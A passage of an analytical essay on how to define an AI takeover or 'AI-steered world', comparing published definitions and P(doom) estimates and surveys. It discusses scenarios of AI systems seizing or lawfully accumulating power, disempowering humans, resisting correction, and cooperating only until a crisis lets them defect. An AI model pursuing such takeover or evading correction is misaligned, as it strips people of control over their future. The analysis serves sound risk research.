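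MacAskill is also pessimistic about humans. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, but that the resulting future might be less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. He had previously put that figure below 1%, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*.

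If he is right, our earlier calculation was too kind to humans. Let the best feasible future now be worth 100 and the future under human control be worth 10. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, allows that a society run by AI systems could come close to the best future if they found the right moral view and wanted to act on it. Suppose this would be worth 95, and ignore what happens on Earth:

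- If the AI systems have a 10% chance of getting there and otherwise create nothing, their future is worth 9.5. The takeover costs only 5% of the expected value and isn't an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition.
- If they have a 1% chance, their future is worth about 1. The takeover costs around 90% of the expected value and is a catastrophe or very close to one.

We have to compare the two futures with each other, even though both look terrible beside the best one. The case for calling the takeover a catastrophe is therefore weaker if humans would steer the world badly, and it depends heavily on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure. Carlsmith's chess example is a reason to think that probability is low for misaligned systems. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of AI futures so full of suffering that they would be worse than nothing.

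However, the 10% for humans is a forecast, and people who still have control can try to raise it. With an 80% chance of survival, raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival. MacAskill's suggestions include preventing a small group of people from taking power, giving AI systems good values that they can reflect on, and making fair rules for space and for digital minds. After a takeover, humans could do these things only if the AI systems let them.

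### Would the survivors have anything to complain about?

Someone could accept that most of the universe's value is at stake and still not care. On some views of ethics, which Greaves calls "person-affecting," it is unclear that failing to create happy people in the distant future is bad at all, since nobody misses out. If only the people who live on Earth matter, and they live well, our example may be an excellent outcome. By contrast, MacAskill suggests that the difference between today's world and the utopia most people imagine might be very small compared with the difference between that utopia and the best feasible future. This comparison will persuade only people who already think that a much larger or richer future is much better.

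If we look only at the survivors, their satisfaction doesn't settle whether the outcome is a catastrophe. MacAskill expects that people in a future dictatorship would probably support their leader, because whoever held power could design new people to do so. AI systems could likewise make the people on Earth support them. Even without such interference, contentment shows only that people like their lives, and they might have preferred another life if they had been free to try it.

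Self-government may also matter for its own sake. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) discusses a thought experiment by the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, who ask us to imagine an AI free of bias, errors and every other technical fault. Even if such a system were also harmless and made our moral decisions better than we could, we might lose something by obeying it. One could argue that a good life includes working out for yourself how to live and taking responsibility for the result, and that a parent who solves every problem for an adult child deprives the child of this, even if the solutions are perfect.

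Bentham's Bulldog suspects that voting is valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. We already hand power to elected representatives, and few people object that children can't vote. But voters can remove their representatives and children grow up, whereas the people in our example can never regain a say over anything beyond the Earth. They still govern themselves on Earth, so if self-government is mainly about controlling your own life and community, they have lost less than people whose laws were all made by an AI.

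Greaves's approach can accommodate the value of self-government, since she allows that a large enough loss of something other than well-being could also make an event an existential catastrophe. The size of this loss is much harder to judge. Someone who values self-government a little would accept having only a small share of it in return for great prosperity, while someone who values it more than comfort would call our example a catastrophe whatever the AI systems did with the stars.

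A more practical worry is that the survivors' good lives would depend on the AI systems' continued goodwill. If AI systems did all the work, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would have little to bargain with. Carlsmith doubts that an agreement to share power with misaligned AI would be stable. If systems with long-term goals had already seized as much power as they could, they would have reasons to keep seizing more, and the Earth would be within easy reach.

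Such an agreement could last if something enforced it. MacAskill describes treaties that two countries could make permanent by building all their military and police AI to uphold the terms and letting each other inspect the systems. Such a treaty could protect the Earth for as long as civilization lasts. But people would have to confirm that the enforcing systems intended to protect them, and after a takeover the AIs on the other side of the treaty would be building and running those systems. Humans would be much safer if they negotiated the treaty while they could still refuse to sign it.

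## Writing the definition, and the objection that it is too vague

Defining an AI-steered world raises the same questions as drafting such a treaty: who counts as human, what the AI systems may decide and how long the terms last. Our short definition is a world whose course depends mainly on the decisions of AI systems that do not robustly pursue human interests. Most of those words allow more than one reading, and the definition doesn't specify how long the condition must last, when it must begin or how it comes about.

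### Which systems count

Companies and governments make decisions that no single person controls, so a definition has to specify whether they are "systems" too. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith counts an organization as human if people are a central part of it, with examples ranging from nations to parent-teacher associations, though he adds that this doesn't make them harmless. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he also treats accurate emulations of human brains as human. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research likewise leaves out any future in which emulated minds, or other digital descendants of people, hold an appreciable share of power.

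A company could get around Carlsmith's rule by replacing its staff with AI systems one at a time. People might still own the shares and sit on the board, while AI systems do all the research, hiring and negotiating, and write the papers that the board approves. The company's formal structure would be the same, but people would no longer be central to it. Uploads raise a different problem, because an emulated person could rewrite her own mind until it had almost nothing in common with the original.

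For this purpose, an organization counts as an AI system if human minds, biological or uploaded, no longer do a significant part of the thinking behind its decisions. An uploaded person who changes can still count as human if she chose the changes freely. Greenblatt treats consent the same way when he counts deaths.

The number of AI systems shouldn't matter. No single person or institution rules the world today, as Carlsmith points out, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans.

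### What counts as steering

Published definitions differ on how much power AI systems must hold. Greenblatt requires them to hold "effectively all power" that belongs to civilizations from Earth. In a reply to a commenter, Carlsmith required only most of the power or resources. In his earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, he doesn't count the result as a full AI takeover if people who helped the AI systems take over end up with a meaningful share of "the actual power to steer the future".

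Suppose AI systems hold 70% of the world's wealth and people hold 30%. This is a catastrophe if the definition requires AI to hold most of the wealth, but not if it requires all or nearly all of it. The percentage also isn't very informative, because the human 30% might include every nuclear weapon or consist entirely of farmland. Chin and colleagues add that someone can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, a driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still picks the destination.

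A better test is who would get their way if people and AI systems wanted different things. For example, people in general might want to stop building robot factories while the AI systems wanted to carry on. AI systems steer the world, with or without a common plan, if they would usually win such disputes over the questions that shape its long-term course, such as who controls armed force, which new AI systems to build, and what to do with the Earth's land and energy.

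The weakness of this test is that the disputes may never happen if AI systems shape what people want.

### What "robustly" adds

Without the word "robustly," AI systems would pass the test if they were treating people well for now, even if they would stop cooperating once a crisis gave them the chance, as in Christiano's 2019 scenario.

A definition of "aligned" can easily be too strict. No human government would meet a standard that required it to serve its people in every conceivable situation. Some researchers have wanted superintelligent systems to share all the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection, which Carlsmith calls "complete alignment." He doesn't think people need this to get the main benefits of such systems safely. An AI system with a slightly wrong idea of fairness would do limited harm if it stopped when people objected, whereas one that never accepted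 correction could do far more, even if its idea of fairness was much better.

"Robustly" should refer to the situations that AI systems are likely to face, including ones where protecting people requires sacrifices and nobody could punish the systems for failing to do so. A world whose AI systems have imperfect aims shouldn't count as AI-steered if people can still correct or replace those systems.

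### Whose interests, and which ones

Greenblatt judges AI systems by their developers' intentions, and Carlsmith by those of their users and designers. Those are good standards for an engineer, but they give odd results when the developer is a tyrant. Suppose a dictator builds an army of robots to crush a revolt, but the robots refuse, depose the dictator and run the country for the benefit of its people. This is an extreme violation of their developer's intentions, yet most of the population is better off. Carlsmith accepts that in some cases AI systems might be right to disobey and the future might go better if they did. A definition concerned with humanity's future should therefore refer to the interests of people in general.

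"Interests" can mean either people's welfare or their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a future AI economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which have food and shelter but neither understand nor influence the systems that provide them. If only welfare counted, people could live like this and the standard would still be met, as long as they were comfortable enough. AI systems could meet a standard based only on wishes by granting requests that ruin the people who make them.

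We can combine the two by asking what people would want for themselves if they were well informed and free from manipulation. Nearly everyone would want to be safe and healthy, and many would want a say in how the world is run. This doesn't settle what AI systems should do when people want incompatible things, but human governments have the same problem.

Some would object that the definition considers only humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett argues that even unaligned AI systems have moral value comparable to ours. He expects them to be conscious, and to share many of our moral concepts because developers train them on human data. Someone who agrees with him might not call it a catastrophe if the world neglected eight billion people for the sake of trillions of flourishing digital minds. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that choosing whose interests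 to represent is a value judgment. The definition can reasonably cover only human interests, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of how good the world is overall.

### How long and by when

Carlsmith's 2021 argument is about permanent disempowerment, and Christiano has estimated the chance that humanity "irreversibly" messes up its future. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* objected that a terrible future might last a long time without being permanent. In the commenter's example, an immortal dictator nicknamed Cyber-Caligula uses AI to hold on to power. People have a 10% chance of utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years under the dictator, after which they face the same odds again.

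Utopia arrives eventually, so nothing irreversible has happened, but on those odds people would wait an average of 9,000 years for it. The same would be true if the tyrant were an AI system instead of a person using one, and a definition that required permanence would not count that wait as a catastrophe.

We could require, instead of permanence, that people have less than a 10% chance of regaining control within a century, judged on the evidence available at the time. Both numbers are arbitrary, but the resulting definition includes the machine equivalent of Cyber-Caligula and excludes a five-year emergency. A century is also long enough that almost everyone alive at the start would normally die before it ended.

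Forecasts also need a deadline. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to find out whether he was right, although his main arguments don't depend on a date. Dung uses 2100. For some of his estimates, Christiano counted ten years from the arrival of AI that makes human labor obsolete. If that AI arrived in 2069 and took over in 2071, the takeover would miss Carlsmith's deadline but fall within Christiano's ten years. A ten-year limit is also more likely to capture a sudden takeover than gradual disempowerment, which could take much longer.

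A calendar date is easier to check, since people may never agree on when human labor became obsolete. The date should apply to the loss of control rather than to any deaths that follow. Under Greenblatt's 300-year limit, a takeover in 2090 could count as the cause of an extinction in 2390.

### Whether the route matters

Greenblatt defines takeover by how AI systems get their power as well as how much they have. They must seize it, so he excludes power they acquire by paying or trading with humans if they largely keep their side of the deals. Carlsmith goes further and excludes every voluntary transfer of power, unless the AI systems got it by manipulating or coercing people. He thinks researchers have too often confused stopping AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways with making sure they use power well once they have it.

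Their exclusions make sense for research on preventing AI systems from grabbing power, but they work less well for describing where the world ends up. Imagine that AI systems offer to cure aging in exchange for everything beyond the Earth. Governments accept, and the systems deliver the cure. This is not a takeover under Greenblatt's definition, even though the AI systems now own almost the whole reachable universe and later generations had no part in the bargain.

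A commenter named Matthew put a harder case to Carlsmith. In it, people give AI systems legal rights, and the systems gradually and lawfully acquire the vast majority of wealth, political power and social status. The AI systems are conscious and extremely competent, most have strange goals, and they can hold office and write new laws. Humans survive and thrive, and many upload themselves and stop calling themselves human. Matthew asked whether this was an AI takeover, whether the AI systems were aligned, whether humans were disempowered, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

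Carlsmith replied that if most of the power ended up with AI systems that weren't descended from human minds, he would call it a takeover and say that humans had lost their power. Whether the takeover was bad would depend partly on whether the systems' strange goals led to a future of very little value. If they did, he would call the systems misaligned, even though they had obeyed the law. But he said the comment was pushing him toward reserving these terms for AI systems that behave uncooperatively. His definition of "loss of control" does this, and he gives law-abiding AI citizens as an example of what it excludes.

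It isn't clear that such a world would stay lawful. In another online debate, one participant argued that AI systems able to outearn everybody would gain little from robbing humans, and would have a reason to protect property rights because newer systems would one day overtake them too. Similarly, societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to grow old. Another participant replied that weak groups with valuable resources have tended to do badly even when their stronger neighbors were divided.

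A third participant cared mostly about what happens in the wider universe, and so thought that losing most of it lawfully would be about as bad as losing it by force. Leaving out lawful routes would defeat the purpose of the definition for someone with this view, but someone who mainly objects to being robbed or coerced would want to leave them out.

The simplest solution is to describe the resulting world first and report separately how it came about. The definition can then make one exception for a handover that people chose knowing they would lose control. A deal that the AI systems honored wouldn't qualify for this exception by itself, and neither would a long series of lawful purchases whose combined effect nobody had considered.

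### The objection at full strength

A critic could say that the original definition must have been bad to need so many repairs. We have discussed seven questions about it: which systems, how much steering, how robustly, whose interests, for how long, by when and by what route. If each has just two reasonable answers, there are 2⁷ = 128 definitions, and a forecaster could avoid ever being shown wrong by choosing one after seeing what happened.

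Worse, two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe, because judging "interests" depends on their values. In Matthew's example, everyone is thriving and nobody has broken the law, but we still have to evaluate the AI systems' strange goals before we can call the outcome good or bad. Defining catastrophe as extinction largely avoids this problem.

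The critic could add that the definition already fits the world we live in, apart from the word "AI." Markets have sold people cigarettes and leaded gasoline, and states have sent millions to die in pointless wars, so neither robustly pursues human interests. Chin and colleagues say that losses of control, as they define them, have long existed, and they cite an argument, similar to Cowen's, that humans can't lose control because they never had it. If we have always lived under systems that don't reliably serve us, it is hard to see why replacing them with AI should count as doom.

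This is a good argument against treating a lack of robustness as a catastrophe in itself. But people can correct markets and states, because they run them. Getting the lead out of gasoline took decades, and people did it through the same governments that had allowed it. Institutions also aren't vastly more intelligent than their members. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Yudkowsky, if Microsoft or Brazil had played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it probably wouldn't have done much better than its own best player. Reformers inside such an institution have a fair chance of outwitting it, but they would have much less chance against AI systems that were better than any human at nearly everything.

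The critic's point is harder to answer for a market run partly by people and partly by machines. If AI companies did more of the buying and selling each year, people would gradually lose the ability to correct the market, and nobody could say exactly when they lost it.

### Where people draw the line

An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users discuss how to do the most good, tested how people understand "doom." It listed eleven outcomes of artificial general intelligence, roughly from worst to best, and asked for the mildest one that the respondent would still call doom:

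1. A catastrophe of suffering.
2. Human extinction.
3. AI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever.
4. AI saves about a thousand people in a bunker while its industry overheats the Earth, and humans eventually repopulate the planet.
5. AI freezes people while the Earth is too hot, then revives them once it recovers.
6. AI causes a disaster that kills perhaps 10% of people, and takes control.
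7. AI causes a similar disaster but doesn't take control.
8. AI takes control without bloodshed and creates a surveillance state to prevent rival AI and human expansion into space, but human welfare otherwise rises rapidly.
9. AI takes control without bloodshed and prevents the same things with a light touch, and human welfare rises rapidly.
10. Some people become very rich, nobody is worse off, and humans control expansion into space.
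11. Everyone is much better off but inequality grows, and humans control expansion into space.

Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% didn't consider disempowerment to be doom. The poll's author had noted that many people concerned with the long-term future regard disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if welfare rises. One participant chose the ninth outcome because confining humans to the Earth would destroy so much of the future's expected value.

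The sample is tiny and self-selected. Even if it were random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Choosing a single cutoff on the list also can't express some views. Someone who defines doom by control would include the sixth, eighth and ninth outcomes but not the seventh, in which many people die but humans stay in charge.

A commenter called the middle of the list unrealistic, arguing that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what AI systems would do, and the question was what people mean by a word.

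Twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass deaths, and the median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass deaths was also 15%. Most respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom, so the author put the median P(doom) at 15%. Including disempowerment would have roughly doubled that figure.

### Vague terms and ambiguous ones

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, like "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. Ambiguity is harmless when people notice it, but it causes trouble when two people use different meanings and each assumes the other means the same thing.

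The word "doom" often causes this kind of trouble. One critic of P(doom) describes meeting people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep thousands alive for science or for trade with aliens. They give their P(doom) as approximately zero. Such a disaster would leave about 80,000 survivors out of eight billion, yet a listener who heard only their P(doom) would think they weren't worried at all. The critic doesn't object to statements such as "I'm worried about AI," because everyone can tell they are vague. A percentage looks exact, so listeners are less likely to ask what it refers to.

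"Disempowerment" is also ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues apply it to what happens to one person in a single chat, such as forming a false belief. Sienicki and Sienicki use "permanent human disempowerment" for humanity's lasting loss of influence over civilization. A headline that AI already disempowers thousands of people a day could be true in the first sense but would mislead readers who had the second in mind. Chin and colleagues point out a similar problem with "loss of control". It can mean that people can't control an AI system or that they can't get the things they care about, and writers often assume that one leads to the other without explaining how.

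Ambiguity does more harm than vagueness because it can make people disagree about the most important cases, while vagueness mostly affects cases near the boundary. Carlsmith observes that these borderline cases often matter less. For example, if we can't tell whether an AI system manipulated someone or merely persuaded them, that may be because what it did wasn't obviously bad. He allows that some borderline cases could still have enormous stakes.

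The stakes in Matthew's example are enormous, and AI systems plainly hold most of the power in it. People classify it differently mainly because some definitions depend on how the systems got that power and others don't, rather than because the definitions are vague. We can resolve this by choosing whether our definition depends on it. We can also choose whether uploads count as human and whether "interests" means wishes or welfare. "Mainly" and "robustly" will always have borderline cases, but so does "tall," and people can still use it in practice.

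### Four cases

The table applies four published meanings to cases from the commenter's example and the poll, and to a case in which a few people rule through AI. Christiano's column uses his idea of takeover, in which AI systems that don't share our values govern the world, and Carlsmith's uses "loss of control."

| Case | Human extinction | Christiano | Greenblatt | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
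| AI systems lawfully gain most wealth and power while people thrive | No | Yes, if the systems don't share our values | No, if they got their power through deals they kept | No |
| AI takes control without bloodshed, keeps humans out of space and makes them much better off | No | Yes, if it doesn't share our values | Yes, if it seized power against its developers' intentions | Yes, if its users and designers didn't intend it |
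| A few people rule the world through obedient AI | No | No | No | No |
| AI takes over and leaves a thousand people in a space station | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The space station case raises the same difficulty as Greenblatt's shelter. The extinction definition excludes it even though about eight billion people die, and the other three definitions put it in the same category as the bloodless takeover.

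All four definitions leave out people who rule through obedient AI. Christiano could still count such rule under his broader category of an irreversibly messed-up future, which covers permanent dystopias of any kind. Carlsmith considers an AI general rogue if it refuses to hand back the army, but not if it invades another country on a dictator's orders.

The bloodless takeover also shows why the label matters. In the debate about whether AI systems would stay lawful, a critic asked whether "catastrophe" included a future in which AI systems owned 99.99% of the universe but every human was vastly richer than today. One of the researchers whose work had prompted the debate said that this wasn't what they meant, and that it would be extremely misleading to include futures in which everyone is better off in every way without being very clear about it. "AI-steered world" is therefore a safer name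 than "doom", which suggests that everybody is dead or miserable.

### A tighter definition

With these repairs, an AI-steered world begins when all of the following are true:

- AI systems, taken together, would usually get their way against people in general on the questions that shape civilization's long-term course. "AI systems" includes any organization in which human minds, biological or uploaded, no longer do a significant part of the thinking.
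- Nobody could rely on those systems, in the situations they are likely to face, to protect what people in general would want for themselves if they were well informed and free from manipulation.
- On the evidence available, people have less than a 10% chance of regaining control within a century.
- People didn't choose this arrangement knowing that they would lose control.

A forecast would add a date, such as 2100, and separate estimates of how many people would die and how the AI systems would gain control. If AI systems take over and kill everyone, the outcome still meets the definition, because no one would be left to regain control.

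The thousand people in the space station live in an AI-steered world unless the AI systems would reliably give them what they want, which is hard to imagine of systems that let everyone else die. The bloodless takeover counts as one too if people would want to settle space, or if their prosperity depends on goodwill that might not last. Matthew's example counts if the AI systems could, and might, rewrite the laws that protect people, unless the public understood where giving the systems legal rights would lead. Greenblatt and Carlsmith would leave out the lawful version, a difference worth mentioning when comparing this definition with theirs.

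The definition leaves out several terrible outcomes. A dictator with an obedient AI army could rule as cruelly as any machine and for just as long. An AI system could release a virus that killed everyone and then break down, leaving nobody to steer the world. People could knowingly hand over control to AI and regret it. AI systems could also seize power and kill a billion people before humans defeated them, possibly without ever meeting the third condition.

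The definition also leaves out what people might do to AI systems. Humans could stay in charge of a world in which they owned, confined and deleted billions of conscious digital workers. A forecaster could expect that future and still give an AI-steered world a probability of zero. Carlsmith fears that his own research on controlling AI could contribute to something later generations would look back on with horror.

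## How the definition changes the probabilities people state

A forecaster who uses this definition leaves out human dictators and accidental plagues. Another forecaster who counts any ruined future will give a higher probability, even if the two agree on how likely each outcome is.

One person's estimates can differ just as much depending on the definition. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future at 46%. A journalist could have reported any of the three as his P(doom).

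### Five questions to ask about any P(doom)

A stated probability means little until we know the answers to these questions:

- Which outcome does the speaker mean? It could be extinction, takeover, permanent disempowerment or any drastic loss of future value.
- What has to cause it? Some people count only AI systems that act on their own aims, while others include people who misuse AI.
- By when? "Within ten years," "by 2100" and "ever" can give very different answers.
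- What is the speaker assuming? A forecast may assume that advanced AI gets built, or that governments do nothing about it.
- How many people die? A takeover could kill nobody or everybody.

Christiano's figures assume that people will try to prevent a disaster, which is easy to forget. When a commenter asked about a world where nobody made that effort, he gave a 50% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, compared with 15% in his normal forecast. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, since companies would do some safety work just to make a good product.

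A discussion on AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains the difficulty by contrasting AI with an asteroid. We can sensibly ask how likely an asteroid is to hit us if nobody tries to divert it. But AI exists only because people build it, so if we leave out what people do, there is no risk to estimate.

A low P(doom) isn't necessarily an argument against regulation. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimists may be expecting governments to ban or restrict AI. If so, citing their forecasts as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

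### Christiano's three numbers

Christiano's figures overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. He also said that 11 of the 20 percentage points for most humans dying came from AI takeover. If every case in which most humans die also counts as an irreversibly damaged future, we can work out the rest by subtraction:

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
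| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Future irreversibly damaged without a takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The ten years begin when people build AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. In the remaining 54% of cases, humanity avoids all of these outcomes.

His probability of an AI-steered world is roughly the 22% in the top row. More than half of his 46% comes from the row below it, which includes destructive wars, permanent dystopias and what one commenter called humanity "going crazy" after it gets powerful AI. Someone who quoted the 46% as the chance of an AI takeover would more than double his estimate.

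Christiano's 20% is the probability that most people die. He explained that by "most" he meant more than half, so a disaster that killed five billion people and left three billion alive would count. He didn't give a separate figure for extinction. One commenter guessed that fewer than 70% of these disasters would kill everyone, which would put extinction below 14%.

The 11% includes only deaths in the first ten years, so dividing it by the 22% chance of takeover may understate the share of takeovers that kill most people. Another commenter noted that if there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people later, the share would rise from 50% to 64%.

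These calculations are rough. Christiano said his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another. The difference between 22% and 20% is therefore too small to mean anything, but the gap between 22% and 46% reflects a real difference between the outcomes. Only the 15% he gave to takeover by AI systems that humans build had much to do with his job. The other 7% of his takeover estimate is for smarter systems that AI builds later.

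### Talking past each other

Vladimir Nesov invented a conversation to show how people can misunderstand each other's P(doom). Alice tells Bob that hers is 90%. She means that people will probably lose control of the future, and isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob takes her to mean extinction and asks why AI would do that. He says his own P(doom) is about 5%, so building AI is worth the risk. But Bob also thinks people are 95% likely to lose control. He doesn't call that doom, because he accepts it as a downside of building AI. Alice leaves believing he thinks loss of control is only 5% likely.

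Alice and Bob expect much the same thing to happen, although they seem to disagree about it. They actually disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable, which they never discuss.

People can also state the same probability while disagreeing about the risk. Suppose two researchers both give a P(doom) of 20%, but one means extinction and the other means takeover. The second thinks a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, which makes extinction 5% likely. They might sign the same open letter without noticing that one of them thinks extinction is four times as likely as the other does.

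Nesov thinks people can state a low P(doom) and still consider disempowerment very likely. Optimists who put doom at 10–20% might also put existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, at 90–98%, because they wouldn't count it as doom if AI systems left humanity the Solar System and took the other four billion galaxies within reach. Nesov suspects that some people claim existential risk is low but, when challenged, defend only the easier claim that doom is unlikely. He mentions Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put "x-risk" at 0–10% in an interview. Nesov considers this an ordinary estimate if Mann meant extinction, but surprisingly low if he was using Bostrom's definition.

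This argument shows only that the two probabilities are consistent. Nesov doesn't name anyone who has stated both, and there is reason to doubt that many people would. One participant in the discussion thought that AI systems which took over the universe but respected our boundaries would be "threading an incredibly fine needle." Nesov replied that he would expect this outcome, because AI systems would give up little by sparing humanity and a lot by giving it the universe.

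Another participant argued that AI systems kind enough to leave us the Solar System would probably do something good with the rest of the universe, so this outcome might not be an existential catastrophe.

Whoever is right about this, people who give a P(doom) should follow Nesov's advice and say whether it includes permanent disempowerment. The ambiguity matters most for the moderate numbers that people usually give, and less at the extremes. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely has at most 5% left for every other outcome, and someone who thinks any existential catastrophe is only 2% likely can't think permanent disempowerment is likely.

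### What individual figures refer to

The table lists some well-known probabilities and the outcome each refers to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio. The probabilities given by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which takes Williams's from a news report.

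| Person | Probability | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given | None given |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | None given |
| MacAskill | 1–40% | Existential catastrophe through AI takeover | None given | None given |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | About 12% | Doom | None given | None given |
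| Buterin | At least 9% | Extinction | 2050 | None given |
| Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | None given |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | None given | None given |
| Williams, 2026 | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Williams might be less pessimistic than Irving, even though he seems more so. If Williams thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that extinction would then be 10% likely, his overall probability of extinction would be (50% × 70%) + (50% × 10%) = 40%, which is lower than Irving's.

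Shlegeris gave his figure in an online discussion and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about how many people a takeover would kill. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, his 35% implies about a 9% chance of extinction through takeover. That is close to Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" for the death of all humans, even though 35% sounds much more alarming. The comparison is inexact because Hubinger's estimate is for the next decade, while Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for people to die out.

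Buterin's two figures imply that extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of his P(doom). A commenter who put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10% thought Buterin's share was much too high. Their P(doom) estimates differ fivefold, but they almost agree on the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050. The date accounts for some of the difference, since AI could also kill everyone after 2050.

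A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how much the cause can matter. This reviewer estimated the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous safeguards have failed:

- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
- More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
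- No near miss persuades people to shut them down (40%).
- The systems are able to kill or otherwise disempower everyone (80%).

Multiplying the reviewer's probabilities gives 2.6%. The reviewer gave roughly another 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Including those cases raises the total to about 10%, about four times as high, although the outcome is the same. Only the 2.6% applies to a world steered by AI.

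### What surveys have asked

Surveys should be easier to compare than remarks in interviews, because everyone answers the same question. They may still interpret it differently. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, contacted about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, where Bensinger himself worked. Forty-four replied. He asked two questions about the chance that the future will be worth "drastically less" than it might have been, each with a different cause:

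- too little technical research on AI safety (median 20%, mean about 30%)
- AI systems that don't do what their deployers want or intend (median 30%, mean about 40%).

Neither question mentions anyone dying. One respondent was unsure whether "drastically less" meant a destroyed world or a wonderful future that could have been even better, and gave 20% as a compromise. Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems' behavior but said their answer would be more like 15% on the narrowest plausible reading.

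Most people who commented on the two overlapping questions gave a higher probability to the one about AI systems' behavior, since developers might ignore good research or apply it badly. But a few gave it a lower probability, because they thought more research could also prevent disasters that didn't involve disobedient AI.

The best-known surveys are larger and come from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace had led four of them by the time she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences or journals completed. Some of them gave a probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Each person saw only one of three versions of the question:

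| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances," no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems," no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances," within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The narrower question about loss of control therefore had a higher median than the broader one. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, since any extinction caused by our inability to control advanced AI is also caused by advances in AI. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, and the 2023 means differ by about 2.7 times their standard error. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

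The same effect is likely with questions about an AI-steered world. If the question describes how AI systems would take control, people may give a higher probability than they would to a broader question that includes the same event.

These results can't show how many researchers fear extinction and how many fear disempowerment, because the question combines them. Someone who was sure that AI would take over but never kill everyone could give the same answer as someone who expected extinction without a takeover. The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. The mean is about three times as high because a minority gave very large probabilities.

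Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because many questions were asked from a "doomer" perspective. He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task.

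That is a fair criticism of another question in the survey, which asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity. The median answer was a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The three questions in the table don't include the assumption.

Other details of a survey can change the probabilities people state far more than the definition does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. When the researchers gave them examples of very unlikely events first, their estimates were nearly a million times lower.

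The probabilities also depend on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, researchers asked the audience at the Harvard book talk almost the same question. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given. People who attend a talk about AI killing everyone are likely to be worried already, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

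Hanania cites a more recent survey of researchers, from December 2024. The median probability they gave for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of them put it at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably echo published surveys in their training data, so they shouldn't count as another 241 opinions.

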